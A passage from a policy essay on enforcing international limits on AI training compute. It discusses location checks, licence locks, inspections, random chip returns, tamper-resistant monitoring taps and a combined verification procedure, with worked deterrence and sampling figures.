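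The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce claims that its 2023 restrictions already covered computing rented to companies in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this reading, which it says was new to the companies concerned. Yet Commerce had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority over rentals. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but by mid-November the Senate had not. If a court struck down the rule before the bill became law, providers could keep serving Chinese customers without a licence.

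### What NVIDIA and the industry object to

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said that a hard-wired control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would look for, and that customers would stop trusting American chips. It distinguished such a switch from features that users can choose to turn on to find or wipe a lost phone.

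NVIDIA's argument about a single point of failure is serious, but much of that risk already exists. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that damages or stops a chip, although they would still have to get it installed. A licence check would add to the risk, even if the licensing key were split among several holders. The argument is strongest against a kill command, which an attacker could use immediately on every connected chip.

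NVIDIA cited as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted from 1993 and to which it kept a means of access. Few people wanted to buy it, and researchers found flaws. The comparison is imperfect, since the Clipper chip let officials read private messages and a licence check needs no access to a customer's data. But the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, is still relevant. It let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, and enforcement over AI chips must also withstand attacks by the chips' own users.

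The phone comparison fails for the same reason. Phone owners leave the feature on because they want to be able to recover a stolen phone. An operator carrying out a prohibited training run wants the feature off, so a control that the user can turn off is useless against that operator.

NVIDIA's position on location has since changed. In March 2026 its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, was still calling the Chip Security Act's requirements untested. This is a reasonable objection to delay-based checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose operators may be trying to fool them. It is a weaker objection to the Act as a whole, because exporters could use on-site audits, which Commerce has long carried out for other sensitive goods. According to Infobae, Foster says NVIDIA's representatives gave him an assurance about complying, but they never put it in writing.

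On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News reports that the company will also limit the types and quantities of chips it sells to particular countries, and has created a chief compliance officer post. NVIDIA now supports legislation to give the remote-access rules explicit authority, though in July it warned that the remote-access proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard.

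None of these commitments lets anyone disable a chip, but they go beyond what NVIDIA accepted in 2025, when it defended optional software under the user's control. The customers concerned must now run the software to keep buying. NVIDIA may have found that location checks cost it few sales, or it may have hoped to avoid stricter laws. Either way, its acceptance of tracking is poor evidence that it would accept licences, because tracking leaves the customer's chips working.

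### Why China distrusts the chips

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in advanced chips, which by then included the recently introduced Chip Security Act. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

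A denial from NVIDIA could not settle the matter, because the company cannot easily prove that tens of billions of transistors contain no hidden switch. The accusation may also have suited a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Chinese officials could also have been sincerely worried, since American lawmakers were openly discussing a control, American companies made the chips, and China had no way to inspect the designs.

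The best reply to this concern is to have experts from several countries review the circuit that checks licences, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, so that buyers know what it can do. A review would not rule out a second, hidden switch elsewhere on the chip. China could reduce that risk by testing samples, but it would probably feel safe only with chips it had made itself, which a foreign authority could not control.

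The regulator objected to tracking as well as to remote shutdown, so a rival may reject even a location check if one country alone demands it. A rival might accept the check more readily under an agreement in which both sides' chips responded to servers that both trusted.

### Who should be able to say no

Some researchers who support work on these mechanisms doubt that governments should rely on them yet. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry and colleagues, has warned against premature confidence in on-chip mechanisms. A government that believes it can control chips after selling them might sell chips it would otherwise have withheld, and it could not take them back if the control failed.

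Policymakers are already considering this trade. Researchers at RAND wrote in 2024 about using built-in controls to exempt some chips from export restrictions. Under Huizenga's June amendment, Commerce would recommend more flexible export rules for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms. This seems reasonable for countries where the main worry is smuggling, because a location check can provide useful evidence. Relaxing the rules because of a location check would be a mistake where the worry is what a government will do with chips that stay where it declared them.

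Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose that several governments approve any new rule or licence. This would also be a political safeguard, because no single government could turn the system against a rival. The safeguard's effect depends on whether the chip runs or stops when the governments disagree.

If a panel of nine governments needs six votes to act, any four can block a decision. Those four can prevent a shutdown if the chips run by default and need a command to stop, but they can cause one by refusing to sign if the chips stop by default and need a licence to run. A high voting threshold therefore protects operators from a kill command but lets a minority shut them down under a licensing scheme.

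A designer could correct this by letting any four of the nine sign a licence, so that six would have to refuse before a chip stopped. But a country with three loyal allies could then license its own prohibited training run, and a thief would need to steal only four keys. Four friendly governments can similarly shield a violator from the kill command. Any threshold that protects a wrongly accused country also protects a guilty one with the same number of allies.

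States will therefore judge a panel more by its membership than by its cryptography. The United States and China might each insist on a veto. The system could then stop smugglers and smaller states, but not the two countries most able to train dangerous models. It would still be useful, because both countries have an interest in stopping a secret project that belongs to neither of them, but it would not enforce an agreement between them.

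Narrowing the panel's mandate might help more than requiring another signature. The mandate could let the panel refuse licences only for sites above a certain size, and only after a set period for appeal, and could reserve some licences for hospitals and other essential services. Each limit would make the lock more acceptable to states and chip makers, but also easier for a violator to evade by delaying through appeals or hiding work in an exempt facility.

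### Accepting location checks and nothing more

A state might let foreign chips report their location but refuse inspectors and remote disabling, with good reason. A delay-based location check reveals only roughly where a chip is and gives foreigners no control over it, and the state can end the check by disconnecting a cable. An inspector may also see code, customers and the layout of a military site. A licence that lets foreigners disable chips remotely gives them power over the country's computing, which they could use during a war or a trade dispute.

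Malaysia is moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The Malaysian government itself would collect the information and decide how to act on it. A country that wants to keep buying American chips can offer this kind of openness while giving up little of its independence.

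The state's freedom to withdraw also makes the arrangement weak against the state itself. If the company in the example had only location checks, every chip could report from its declared building throughout the prohibited run. The reports would help to show that nobody had moved the chips, but they would not reveal the run or stop it.

The foreign government would then have to rely on measures outside the building. It could ask the host state to act, stop future chip deliveries, freeze assets and press foreign cloud providers to close the company's accounts. In the earlier deterrence calculation, a $94 million penalty was enough to deter a $150 million gain when disabling worked 30% of the time. If nobody can disable the chips, the penalty has to be twice as large, and larger still if detection is less likely.

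| Chance of detection, with no way to disable the chips | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $150 million | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $188 million | $500 million |
| 40% | $375 million | $1 billion |

The lower row may be more realistic, because location checks don't reveal prohibited use and a state that refuses inspectors blocks the best source of evidence. Better intelligence would then deter as much as a much larger fine, since doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty the government must be able to collect.

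A penalty is hard to collect if the company has few assets abroad. To avoid this, a buyer could place a deposit with a neutral bank when the chips arrive, and lose it if an agreed tribunal found a serious violation. This would require no lock in the chip and no inspectors in the building. But a deposit of $500 million on chips worth $312 million would drive away most honest buyers, so deposits would have to be smaller and could deter only violations that bring smaller gains. A state that expected a decisive military advantage would accept the loss of its deposit.

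Control over future supply can be a stronger hold on a state that is still building its computing capacity. A government that hopes to buy 100,000 chips over the next three years has a reason not to risk losing them for a run on 10,000 chips. That reason weakens as deliveries arrive, and it disappears if the state can make comparable chips itself. A seller that relies on future deliveries for leverage would therefore do better to spread them out than to ship the whole order at once.

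## Arranging physical access before it is needed

The host country in the example turned inspectors away after the training run had started, when a visit could only have produced evidence against the company. A few years earlier, while the company was still waiting for its 10,000 chips, the host had little to hide and wanted the chips delivered, so it might well have agreed to visits. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US government can make verification a condition of export. Buyers are most likely to accept this condition before they have the chips.

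A signed agreement can't guarantee that inspectors get in, but it makes refusing them a breach, so the other parties can respond without first proving what is happening inside. It also leaves time to prepare. Inspectors can't check an inventory without knowing which chips should be there, and Avellar and Grunewald want the company to supply serial numbers, a rack plan and the names of its representatives before each visit. There would be too little time to arrange all this after a tip, because 10,000 H100s pass 10^24 operations in about three days at the speed assumed so far. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which cuts the time to 1.2 days.

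### From cameras to the circuit breaker

The table lists six forms of access, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Form of access | What it adds to messages from the chips | What the host has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Shows whether machines that stop replying are still in place | A constant view of the server rooms |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Lets the auditor choose where to look | A view of any rack the auditor picks |
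| Return of randomly chosen chips | Puts the chip itself in the verifier's hands | The loss of a few chips for some days |
| Short-notice inspection | Lets the verifier follow cables and test running machines | Foreign visitors at a day's notice |
| Permanent inspectors | Closes the gaps between visits | Foreigners in or around the building at all times |
| Custody of the building's power | Lets the verifier stop the chips without the operator's help | Outside control over whether its computers run |

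The main weakness of video is that it can be forged, because AI can generate a live feed of a server room that looks compliant. Avellar and Grunewald would have the auditor control an encrypted stream from cameras, each identified by its own secret key. Each camera would be in view of another, so anyone tampering with one would appear on the other. They also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, since a forger would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

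In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditor has just made up. This needs no installed equipment, so it suits sites that refuse permanent cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both kinds of video as "Medium", lower than a visit.

An inspector in the room can also make the timed tests from computer security research much more useful. These tests work poorly over the internet because network delays vary and another machine can help compute the answer. An inspector can connect a trusted computer directly to a server and unplug the server's other network cables, which mostly solves both problems.

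The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a country 24 hours to admit a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. Each inspection also needs the governing council's consensus, so the provision would be more useful against other countries than against the United States or China.

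The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two permanent inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. A less intrusive arrangement is to station inspectors at the gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain former missile factories, and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the sites. Inspectors at a data centre's gate would notice 160 tonnes of servers leaving, but could not tell what the chips in the building were computing.

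Custody of the power supply means that the verifier's staff, or someone both sides trust, control the main breakers, the backup generators and the batteries. The operator could try to bypass the breakers with new cables, but rewiring a 10-megawatt supply takes electricians and heavy equipment, so it is slower and more visible than changing a program. The host state's police could also remove the staff, so the breakers could be set to cut the power unless the staff regularly renewed a permission. After an eviction, the power would stay on only until the last permission expired, though the operator could use that time to work on the wiring.

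### Asking for 60 chips

In a random return request, the verifier picks serial numbers from a register and asks the owner to send in those chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for shipping them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check each chip and return it, and the government could lend replacements in the meantime.

Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips and 500 of them, or 5%, have gone to another country. A verifier asks to see 60 chips chosen at random. Each has a 95% chance of being present, so the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and the verifier finds at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. In general, if a share p of the chips is missing and the verifier asks for n chips, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

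| Share of chips missing | Chance of finding at least one with 60 requests | With 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

Fleet size hardly matters, so 60 requests would work about as well for a million chips. This makes returns cheap for large owners. The 60 chips in transit, at about $31,000 each, are worth less than $2 million, out of a fleet worth $312 million.

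The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict or influence the choice, and that the register is complete, since nobody can request a chip that was never registered. It also assumes that a missing chip always fails the test. This is less certain, because 60 requests would select only about three missing chips on average, and an operator could fly three chips back for the test. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours. The verifier could make this harder by also demanding a delay-based location check within minutes of the request. To pass both tests, the operator would need to have copied the chip's secret key and to get the chip back in time.

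Honest owners can also fail the check because chips break. At the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 11 of 10,000 chips would break in three months. If the owner threw them away and updated the register only quarterly, 60 requests would have about a 6.5% chance of including at least one of them. The verifier could demand a visit only after two chips were missing. That would cut false alarms to about 0.2%, but it would also lower the chance of catching an operator from 95% to 81% if 5% of its chips were missing. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a better solution by requiring owners to treat broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. An honest owner would then still have the broken chip to send in.

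If an operator refuses to return a chip, the verifier should count it as missing. Otherwise, a dishonest operator would refuse the requests it could not meet. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a chip that fails to arrive leads to an investigation or a visit rather than an immediate penalty. This seems right, because a refusal suggests that the chip is not at its registered location but is almost no evidence of how it is being used. The company doing the prohibited training run could return all 60 chips on time, since it has never moved any of them.

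### Replica servers

An operator can also deceive inspectors who come to the building. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

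These are allegations, but the method could plausibly fool any inspector who only reads labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the company's representatives against the names it submitted beforehand, testing whether the equipment works, and looking for signs of replaced labels or stickers. A stronger check would use the serial numbers only for screening, then have a switched-on chip sign a challenge.

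An empty replica can't sign the inspector's challenge, but a better one might contain a small computer that forwards it to the real chip abroad. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from the network before issuing the challenge. The same precautions apply to returned chips, since an owner could put the right serial number on the wrong chip.

### Gathering chips into monitored facilities

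Inspectors can't watch thousands of small sites, so Scher and colleagues would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over any network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

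The limit works together with thresholds on the size of each training run:

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

Models that existed before the agreement would have a stricter limit of 10^23 operations on further training, because many of them have already used more than 10^24. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist could do small training runs freely.

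An operator could try to avoid monitoring by splitting 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16. The draft bans this, but inspectors would still have to find the 625 sites. The draft also restricts research on training methods that spread the work over many sites, to make this evasion harder.

Countries would have 120 days to locate these groups, register them and bring them under monitoring, and would have to update the register every 90 days. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own estimates. According to a table in its appendix, countries would register groups of 10,000 chips on the first day and groups of 100 by day 100, but groups of 16 only in the second year.

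Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a shared facility and use them over a network. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body.

The host would give up a lot of secrecy. The register would show other countries where its computing power is and how much it has. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the developer would have to report all its code and data to the technical body. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data from the site, but they could remember what they saw. For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments may not sign without this exception, but it also gives them a reason to call a data centre sensitive.

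The loss of sovereignty is greater still. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of these training runs in writing, even in a third country. Scher and colleagues also consider it an advantage that chips are easier to disable when they are in a few places, but a host country might see a list of those places as identifying targets.

### Monitoring equipment that neither side has to trust

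Permanent inspectors would see less of the host's secrets if machines did most of the checking. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes adding such machines to existing data centres. Cankaya also works at MIRI, and the paper is a working draft that asks experts to find its mistakes. The system uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and hashes, short strings that change if anyone alters the data:

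1. Taps copy all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers and compute hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way of reproducing it exactly.
2. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to the operator, who recomputes them to make sure the taps are not leaking anything else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data to an audit room on the site, which has no ordinary connection to the outside.
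4. At least three sets of computers in the room repeat the declared work and compare the results. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. A short verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

An operator fails the check if it can't produce data matching a hash. It should also fail if it lies about the work, because repeating the calculation would give a different result. Like the chip returns, the system relies on sampling, so if 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. Unlike the chip returns, these checks can run automatically every day.

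The design avoids the weakness that the TEE.fail attack exploited, because it does not depend on a secret key inside the operator's processors. Both sides need to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as the glass splitters. But the taps miss any traffic that goes around them, so guards, cameras or sensors would have to monitor everyone who enters, the equipment they touch and the cables to the taps. Inspectors would also check randomly chosen parts.

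The chips might still send signals past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, which is easier than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking a 2 TB model would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry more than 100 characters of text per second, enough to leak some of a model's answers.

This would reveal less of the host's confidential information than showing inspectors its code and data. The remaining risk is mainly in the audit room, where the verifier's computers handle the company's models and customer data. A malicious computer could leak one bit of information each time it caused an error on purpose, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of errors. The host would still have to accept foreign equipment and supervision inside its building, and the operator would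 have to keep records it might prefer to delete.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the company's 10,000 chips, those limits would be $31 million and $3 million. These figures and the aim of installing the system within weeks or months are targets rather than estimates. Nobody has built the whole system. The open problems Cankaya lists include installing the taps securely, explaining all the traffic that leaves a server and telling a technical fault from cheating. Monitoring training is harder than monitoring a model that serves customers, because it needs either a much larger guarded area or taps on much faster links.

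The design also assumes that a violator wants to stay hidden. If the company expelled the guards and cut the taps, much as North Korea did with inspectors and cameras, the verifier would quickly know, but the chips would keep running.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Messages and agreed inspections can't reach chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Public research has located only a minority of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities housing about 3 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (15%), although it has traced 15.7 million to an owner. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

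These figures understate what a government could find. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, while a government can demand sales records and electricity data. But an inspector needs to know which building the chips are in, not only who owns them.

Satellites can help detect large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Satellites may miss facilities with fewer chips. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, so the real detection limit could be lower, especially for intelligence agencies. It could also be higher if the owner hides the cooling equipment.

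Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power draw of about 100 H100-equivalents. If a country had 1,000 suspicious buildings, inspectors limited to 20 challenge inspections a year would need 50 years to visit them all. They would need a witness, a sales record or some other clue to choose the right ones.

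Spotting training sites from space will get harder if training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and its building would no longer stand out.

In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. It learned from this failure and began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, that information would include findings from smuggling investigations, interviews with data-centre technicians, and reports from protected whistleblowers.

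Tracking new chips from the factory would also keep the stock of hidden chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, the verifier would need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Chips that stayed hidden would then age, although better training methods would offset some of the loss.

### A procedure that combines the means

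An agreement could extend the sequence that Avellar and Grunewald propose, from remote checks to visits, by fixing before the chips arrive what follows a refused visit. For a site with 10,000 chips, it might work like this:

1. Before delivery, the owner registers every chip, and the maker installs the location and licence checks. The parties approve a list of inspectors, seal a meter onto the site's power supply, and agree who controls the breakers.
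2. During normal operation, the chips answer location and identity checks every day and receive short licences. The verifier also requests random returns.
3. A stated trigger entitles the verifier to a visit within 24 hours. It could be 500 chips staying silent for a day without a good explanation, two missing chips out of 60 requested, or credible evidence from a witness.
4. If the host or the operator refuses the visit, the authority stops renewing licences.
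5. If the licences run out and the meter still shows the site drawing close to full power, the person in charge of the breakers cuts the supply.

The trigger is 500 silent chips, well above the 200 that would be offline for ordinary reasons at the rate assumed earlier. A local network failure could still set it off, so the owner needs a chance to explain.

After a trigger, the chips could keep running for up to the visit deadline plus the licence length. The table shows how much computing 10,000 H100s could do in that time if their licences were renewed just before renewals stopped.

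| Licence length | Renewals stop | Longest time the chips can run after the trigger | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | When the visit is refused, 24 hours after the trigger | 4 days | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 days | At the trigger | 3 days | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 day | When the visit is refused, 24 hours after the trigger | 2 days | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | At the trigger | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 |

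A three-day licence that looked acceptable on its own therefore allows too much computing if the operator also gets a day to let inspectors in. Stopping renewals as soon as an inspection is triggered would save time but could shut down an honest data centre over a false alarm. For a site of this size, it seems better to issue one-day licences and keep renewing them unless the operator refuses access, provided the site has a reliable backup connection.

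The power cut-off matters most if the operator has defeated the licence check. In the earlier deterrence example, the company would break even if the government could disable its chips about 60% of the time. Suppose the remote lock works 30% of the time, and the power cut-off, which the host might block, works 60% of the time. If the two fail independently, at least one works 72% of the time, which is enough to deter the company. But an operator that has prepared for one has probably prepared for the other, so the real figure would be lower. If the host state is behind the violation, it can block the power cut-off and help the operator attack the lock. The other parties would then have only sanctions, supply cut-offs or force.

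The procedure also has to protect operators that did nothing wrong. If inspectors find no violation, the authority should restore any withheld licences that same day, and the party that demanded the visit should pay for the lost computing time. Without these rules, a rival could repeatedly disrupt a data centre by submitting weak tips.
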